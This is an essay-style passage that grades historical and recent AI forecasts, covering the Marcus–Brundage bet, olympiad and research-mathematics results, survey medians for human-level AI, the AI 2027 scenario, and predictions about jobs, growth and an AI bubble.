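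Altman wrote "may", so strictly speaking no outcome could prove him wrong, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast as missed. Programmers did start using agents every day in 2025, which arguably makes the first part of it true, but there is little sign that agents changed what companies as a whole produced that year. Marcus's forecast that agents would be hyped throughout 2025 but "far from reliable" was more accurate. At the end of the year, the best models succeeded 80% of the time only on software tasks that would take a person about an hour or less.

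Whether the forecast about code came true depends on whose code counts. Amodei was talking about jobs, so one reader of jessicata's scorecard suggests that he meant 90% of economically useful code. Others discuss whether he meant lines of code, or only code at Anthropic. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Google said that AI generated nearly half of its code. Google uses AI far more than most companies, so the figure for the whole industry was certainly below 90%. In January 2026, Anthropic put its share at 70–90%. The forecast was therefore months too early for Anthropic and much too early for the industry.

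This fits a rule of thumb that Todd derived from recent forecasts. When the head of an AI company says that something will happen in six months, it tends to happen in six to eighteen months. Forecasters with less commercial interest in AI often underestimated how fast it would improve. Todd expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast, but they reached 53% a year early.

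### Ten tasks for 2027

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote a much better test than Musk's. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

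A panel of judges will decide. Ten unrelated systems, one for each task, would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. A task can count even if nobody has done it, as long as it could be done with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

| Task | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it | Plausible, but no thorough public test |
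| Do the same for a new novel | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Open, because models still invent facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close: near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but only in simple turn-based games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Open: courts keep finding invented cases, though a system can check each one in a database |
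| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Disputed: models write programs of this length, but not reliably without bugs |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, almost unaided | Not met |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, almost unaided | Not met |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, almost unaided | Not met in the sciences; the nearest results are in mathematics |
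| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close: AI writes such proofs for major theorems, but nobody has run the agreed test on twenty papers |

Early in 2026, jessicata thought models could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the ten tasks. One reader replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also pass the programming task. On 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results the next day, and the autumn's computer-checked proofs have since made his figure too low. His figure also uses a stricter standard than the bet, because it counts only demonstrated successes, while the bet is about what is feasible.

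Marcus is still in the better position, because Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. The book, the screenplay and the discovery all require work at the level of the best people in the world, and Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven tasks. His best chance may be to persuade the judges that a great mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

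## Mathematics and original discovery

Mathematics is a good test of whether machines can discover anything new, because a proof is either valid or not, a computer can often check it, and mathematicians have long lists of unsolved problems.

### The theorem due by 1967

In 1957, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but none did. When the forecast came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do and on what counts as important.

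In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved a conjecture from 1852 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of these could occur in the smallest map needing a fifth colour. The theorem was important, but Appel and Haken planned the proof themselves.

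In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students had failed to prove it. EQP searched for about eight days, combining equations into new ones until it had a proof. People had already shown that proving a simpler equation would be enough, and EQP found the proof of that equation. The conjecture is a weak example of an "important" theorem, since few mathematicians needed the answer.

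| Result | The computer's part | Importance | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Checked cases that people had chosen | High | 9 |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Found the proof, after people had simplified the goal | Modest | 29 |
| OpenAI's results, 2026 | Found the proofs, mostly from a single prompt | High for several | 59 |

Only the 2026 results clearly meet every part of the forecast, so it came true 59 years late. EQP's success did not lead to a series of famous theorems, because longer proofs run into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. Today's models avoid much of this explosion because they have learned which steps are worth trying.

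### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system (axioms with mechanical rules of proof) that contains ordinary arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used this to argue that no machine can equal a human mathematician. The argument has three premises:

1. If a mathematician's mind works like a computer program, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical truths that the mathematician can come to know.
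2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.

The mathematician then knows something that F cannot prove. This contradicts the first premise, so the mind is not a program.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published the standard reply in 1960: the third premise is unjustified. The mathematician can prove that G is true *if* F is consistent, but F can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a program as complicated as a mind. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

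Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and can see that the methods they finally accept are sound. Even if that is true, their minds might still work like a sound program, as long as they could not know which program it was.

The argument is also of very little use for predicting which theorems machines will prove. Hardly any problem that mathematicians work on is a Gödel sentence of the system they use, so a machine could solve all of their problems and still fall short of Lucas's ideal mathematician. Penrose concluded more broadly that mathematical understanding is not computation. If he is right and great discoveries require that understanding, computers should never make them. Computers have now made some, so anyone who still agrees with Penrose about understanding has to accept that great discoveries can happen without it.

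### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students get nine hours to solve six problems. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for a gold medal.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of AI's dangers since the early 2000s, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They were looking for a short-term question on which their views of AI led to different forecasts. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament,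 superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.490 |
| Play-money market in 2022, after a trader bet it down from 58% | 40% | 0.360 |

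All of them had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. The trader who pushed the market down had called the price "a steal". The reader who said 30% offered only an intuition that the contest would be easier than most people thought.

Christiano proposed measuring the result in bits of evidence. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which is one bit. No gold would raise Christiano's relative credibility by a factor of only 1.10 (0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. By the same measure, the medal favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by a factor of almost four. Christiano later agreed that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky over this, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

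Christiano's second, less well-known forecast turned out better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. This usually meant the sixth problem, but he would use the third if it was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and the sixth was about algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, on algebra, but not the third, on combinatorics. In 2025 neither company's model solved the sixth. His forecast therefore held, with a Brier score of 0.0016.

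He had also warned that the medal was a noisy test, because an AI with four attempts might get a set of problems that happened to suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes something close to this. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. But Christiano had mostly imagined specialised programs working through geometry and inequalities. The winners were language models, which made the result more significant for the rest of mathematics.

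Forecasts made closer to the contest were better. In comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a play-money market that covered only 2025, traders put the chance at 63–70%. They also mentioned real-money markets near 30%, though these may have required an open-source model.

### FrontierMath and the Millennium problems

Olympiad problems don't require university mathematics. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. By August 2025 the best models could solve about a quarter.

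That month Todd joined a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Aigazine reports that 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030. If 94% counts as solving it, AI did so more than three years before 2030, and the other 77% were wrong.

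FrontierMath's problems have known answers. The Millennium Prize Problems did not when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. At the start of 2026 only one had fallen, the Poincaré conjecture, as Pagel (2026) recalls in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected a machine to solve a Millennium-type mathematics problem in 27 years, or about 2050, and to produce theorems good enough for the top journals in 22 years, according to VentureBeat. A similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for the Millennium-type problem, Todd reports. The expected date moved back about four years during a year in which AI got much better at mathematics.

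Other forecasters expected this sooner, but still later than it happened. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel that Todd joined, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Aigazine, the panel's figure for 2030 was 20%. Since it happened in 2026, these forecasts score 0.16 and 0.64. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

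Some low forecasts were right. On clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question with a mid-2025 deadline, 73 forecasters gave a median of 1%, and no AI system solved one by then. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035. It is still open because it requires an AI working independently and a proof published in a journal.

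Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress. In April 2025 he said that AI would match the very best graduate students in mathematics within a year. Todd credits a forecast Schmidt made that July with anticipating the results of 2026, and notes that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was proved wrong within fifteen months. Schmidt's overall record is less impressive, since he also said in April 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year.

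### The results of 2026

In July 2026 AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026) describes mathematicians' unease in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. On 28 August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*.

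Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result was that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the proof needs a smooth outside force acting on the fluid and that the case without one remained open. The official problem statement allows such a force. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing, and the proof built on an approach by the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

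On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The rest need human checking, so the exact total may still change.

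A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so people had to check more than the proof itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein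 (2026) ran his own checks and found that the whole proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore belongs to a single formal system of the kind Lucas thought inferior to a human mathematician.

It is less clear how much the machine contributed to the discovery. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it excluded one result because an author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and machine contributions. The October results are therefore better evidence that machines can make discoveries on their own, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important theorem.

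There were many such successes. Leech and colleagues report that the October proofs alone cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and finds no precedent for this in the history of science.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

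The survey medians of 2050 and 2054 are close to what someone would expect without any help from machines. People had solved one Millennium problem in the 24 years to 2024, and at that pace they would solve another in about 2048. Many researchers may have judged the problems by how long people had failed to solve them, which, as Go had already shown, is a poor guide to how long machines will take.

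Christiano remarked that the Olympiad question had almost no trend to extrapolate, and that few people had invested in automatic theorem proving. Even after progress became measurable, many forecasters expected it to slow. Todd says that in early 2025 he set his forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024, and the faster one continued. He had also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equal progress. When scores keep doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can be improving quickly while they are still low.

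A low success rate can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the problems it received. At that rate, a mathematician who gave a model ten such problems would have a 38% chance of seeing it fail on all of them, while a company that tried thousands would get hundreds of results.

Many people also believed that original insight differs in kind from solving set problems. Todd says he gave 7% partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". This was a reasonable view, because an Olympiad problem has a short solution known to its author, and a contestant spends an hour and a half on it. Research can take years, and nobody knows beforehand whether the available methods will work.

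The October results suggest that the two kinds of work have more in common than this implies. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used it in two solutions that he calls "deeply creative", on problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. If much of what people call insight is seeing that a known trick fits an unexpected problem, a model trained on most of the literature has a great advantage.

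Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples. This does not fit another explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

A skeptic who believes in insight could still make a narrower prediction, that machines will not create the concepts and questions that start new fields. Sauer had invented the trick, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach to Navier–Stokes, and people chose nearly all the problems. But this would be a new prediction, and much weaker than the one that failed. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He now objects to people who deny they ever doubted this would happen and then name some other achievement to wait for.

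Some people who value something beyond theorems are applying a standard that predates AI's recent results, not moving the goalposts. In April 2026, before the year's most famous results, Bessis (2026) opened *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the work on the Riemann hypothesis has barely begun. Alpöge said written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

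## Dates for human-level AI, jobs and profits

Whether a predicted date for human-level AI was right depends on the definition. Broadly, human-level AI is a machine that can do about everything people do with their minds. Some forecasters use a stricter definition, such as a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a human worker, and others use a much looser one. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly another name for human-level AI) by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. jessicata marks the prediction false, but by his definition OpenAI and Anthropic had AGI in 2026. By the broad definition nobody has it yet, so every predicted date that has passed was too early.

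### The early dates

I. J. Good, who coined "ultraintelligent machine", gave at least four dates in eleven years. Muehlhauser traced them to their sources.

| Year | What Good expected | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", which could then help design a better one | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | An explosion in science as machines design better machines | 1978 |
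| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later, so the expected wait for the machine grew by eight years. Even the last year of the 1970 range was too early.

In 1967 Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. In 1961, at 33, he had said more cautiously that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime, but they had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1977 John McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2477.

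The field was less hopeful than its founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so only the last group can still be right. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over its 30-year range, the median date was about 2014.

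After that, people almost stopped publishing forecasts with dates. In the collection Muehlhauser examined, only three individual forecasts date from 1971 to 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power.

### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

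The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But many forecasts clustered between 16 and 25 years from when they were made, including 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

One cynical explanation for predicting AI in twenty years is that the date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will catch the mistake during their career. Another, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

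AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports that errors in the analysis have cast doubt on the finding that experts do no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Similar dates from the two groups are also weak evidence for that finding, because the non-experts may have got theirs from experts.

Muehlhauser objects that the sample is narrow. In a later version of the collection, 46 of 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had ties to the last two groups, since one of the futurists had co-founded it and its website published most of the interviews. A search by people who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

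The clustering may therefore reflect a few social circles more than AI experts in general. The choice of sample matters less for the wide disagreement, because if two experts name dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more.

### How the survey medians moved

Surveys reach researchers who would never publish a date of their own. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of about 170 AI experts from 2012 and 2013. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the medians from three later surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

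| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016, researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022, researchers | The same | 2060 |
| 2023, researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2026, expert panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals and at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
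| 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

The researchers' median date for human-level AI moved one year from 2016 to 2022, although AlphaZero and GPT-3 appeared in that time. It then moved thirteen years in the year after ChatGPT's release.

The 2026 panel was more conservative than the 2023 researchers, though their dates look similar. Its date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point in about 2057. The panel thus expected an easier milestone, with no physical work, ten years later than the researchers expected the harder one. Part of the gap may come from the question, which asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. But the panel also underestimated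 progress on nearer-term questions, such as those about FrontierMath and three-hour software tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the two dates should be close, and a gap this large means that at least one of them can't be a considered judgement.

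The results also depend on who is surveyed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the participants in a survey on AI progress expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is seventeen years earlier than the date from the researchers' surveys, which used the same definition. Most participants had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and many were worried about its dangers. A survey median mostly reflects what a particular group believes, and there is no record yet of any such group getting this date right.

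Company heads have given the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei said AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His prediction still has another year to come true.

### Two graded scenarios

A scenario describes the steps leading to a result, so readers can check it years before its final date. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario. It described models that reason in steps before answering and training runs that cost $100 million.

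In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right, and listed these mistakes:

| Event | Kokotajlo's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US restricts exports of AI chips to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda becomes much more common | Before 2026 | Had not happened by April 2025, according to Alexander |

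Two of the three errors were predictions that something would happen later than it did, which is unusual for an enthusiast. The verdict on Diplomacy is a little generous to Meta's program Cicero, because finishing in the top tenth of players in an online league is not the same as beating the best. Alexander was also not a neutral judge, because he was announcing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo and others.

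That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by about the end of the year. *AI 2027* presented this as the single most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates were somewhat later.

| Item | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | About 81% at the end of 2025 |
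| Revenue of the leading AI company in September 2026, at a yearly rate | $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Overall pace up to the end of 2025 | 100% | About 65% |
| Overall pace up to August 2026 | 100% | 70–90% |
| How much AI speeds up AI research, November 2026 | 100% | About five months ahead |

The revenue comparison is Todd's, but the figures for pace come from AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. Its assessment was harsher than that of an outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, which put events only about a month behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's own review from February 2026, arrived at the 65% and called progress on SWE-bench surprisingly slow. The project calculated that, at that pace, the rapid phase would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a year or so later if investment slowed.

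Their lowest mark, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up research. One of them told Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had discussed the grades, that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with. The low mark therefore reflects that revision as much as a failed forecast.

By November the same item had gone from worst to best. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

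One estimate for one company is weak evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 AI's share would be only about 1.2. If the estimate is right, the scenario looks accurate, but its authors' later, more careful model does not.

The forecasters' dates have swung accordingly. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland's model, with every parameter set to his median estimate, gave March 2032 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones working without AI. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved a related milestone, the automation of programming, more than a year closer. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates. In November, all three thought the superhuman researcher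 would probably arrive in 2027.

Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in early 2026. Only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025. Forecasters should respond to news, but two reversals by whole groups in three years are a reason to put a wide margin of error on their latest dates.

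A third scenario, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and the rest undecided. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall far behind. The best of them are now only some months behind the leading companies' models.

### Jobs and growth

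Even when AI can do a job, it doesn't replace anyone until an employer buys it, trusts it and reorganises the work around it. Forecasts of job losses often leave this out. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many people repeated the estimate as a forecast of unemployment, and that forecast was wrong. Ten years later about 17 million more Americans were in work. The rise in employment doesn't refute the original estimate, which was about which jobs computers could take over.

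Warnings with short deadlines have proved wrong. In 2025 an account on X predicted that after six more months of improvement, an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. jessicata marks this prediction false. Eric Schmidt's forecast that AI would replace most programmers within a year was also wrong. Hinton's advice about radiologists is an older example.

In May 2025 Amodei made his best-known warning, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so the prediction is still open. In a forecast that jessicata recorded the same year, Guive Assadi gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the following five years.

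People who expected little change have so far been right about the economy as a whole. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

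The effect on young workers is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in total employment. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. These results fit warnings about entry-level jobs much better than warnings about mass unemployment.

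In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the most precise forecast of a small effect on productivity. He used estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work, within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of that 4.6% by about 14.4%, total productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade.

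The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how much work AI takes on. If AI took on three times as large a share, the gain would be about 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the actual figure was 5.7%. AI can assist with work without doing it at a profit, so this figure doesn't refute Acemoglu's 4.6%, but it does make his estimate look low with eight years to go. The panel also expected 18% by 2030, which now requires growth of only 26% a year.

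People have adopted AI somewhat faster than experts forecast, but its effects on output have stayed as small as most experts expected. Skeptics who said in 2024 that AI would not transform the economy by 2026 were right, though any who said that people would not use it were wrong.

### Revenue and predictions of collapse

An AI industry has collapsed before. In the early 1980s, companies began selling expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow subject. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. At a panel in 1984, AI researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a term Muehlhauser traces to this discussion. Their warning proved right at the end of the decade, when many of the companies failed, although some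 of their programs had been worth the money.

The best-known prediction of another collapse comes from Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter against the AI industry. He is also a publicist whose clients include technology companies, some of them in AI, according to Longreads (2025). In March 2024 he began arguing that AI is a bubble, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Luu checked Zitron's claims in 2026 and found nearly all of them wrong (*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*).

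| Zitron's claim | What it is about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow | Business | In 2025 revenue grew 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year is absurd | Adoption | It reached 750 million |
| Nobody will realistically buy Cursor, the maker of a programming tool | Business | It sold for $60 billion |
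| January 2026: models are "basically the same as they were a year ago" | Capability | Scores on FrontierMath had risen from under 2% to 40% in about a year |
| OpenAI will collapse within 12 to 24 months unless it raises much more money | Profitability | It raised the money |

Luu didn't score the claim about OpenAI, because the company already expected its costs to exceed its income, and any company in that position has to raise money or close. Leaving the claim out was fair to Zitron, since enthusiasts on Reddit had listed it as a failure. His claim that the industry would "evaporate" without venture capital is similar, because nobody can test it while that funding continues.

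Luu chose the predictions informally, by asking ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, reading the posts it linked to, and removing any predictions that no outcome could refute. Luu also grades strictly, and once gave 7% to the same Kurzweil forecasts that Armstrong's volunteers gave 42%. A percentage from such a list wouldn't mean much, but strict grading doesn't change the fact that Google exceeded a target by half.

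Zitron's deeper mistake was to treat several doubts as one. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's list of them, which includes the claims that AI has no uses, that the revenue figures are false, that adoption is a fad, and that companies will never build the planned data centres. Some of these can be true while others are false. A useful product can lose money, as the railways and the early internet did, and a popular one can leave GDP almost unchanged.

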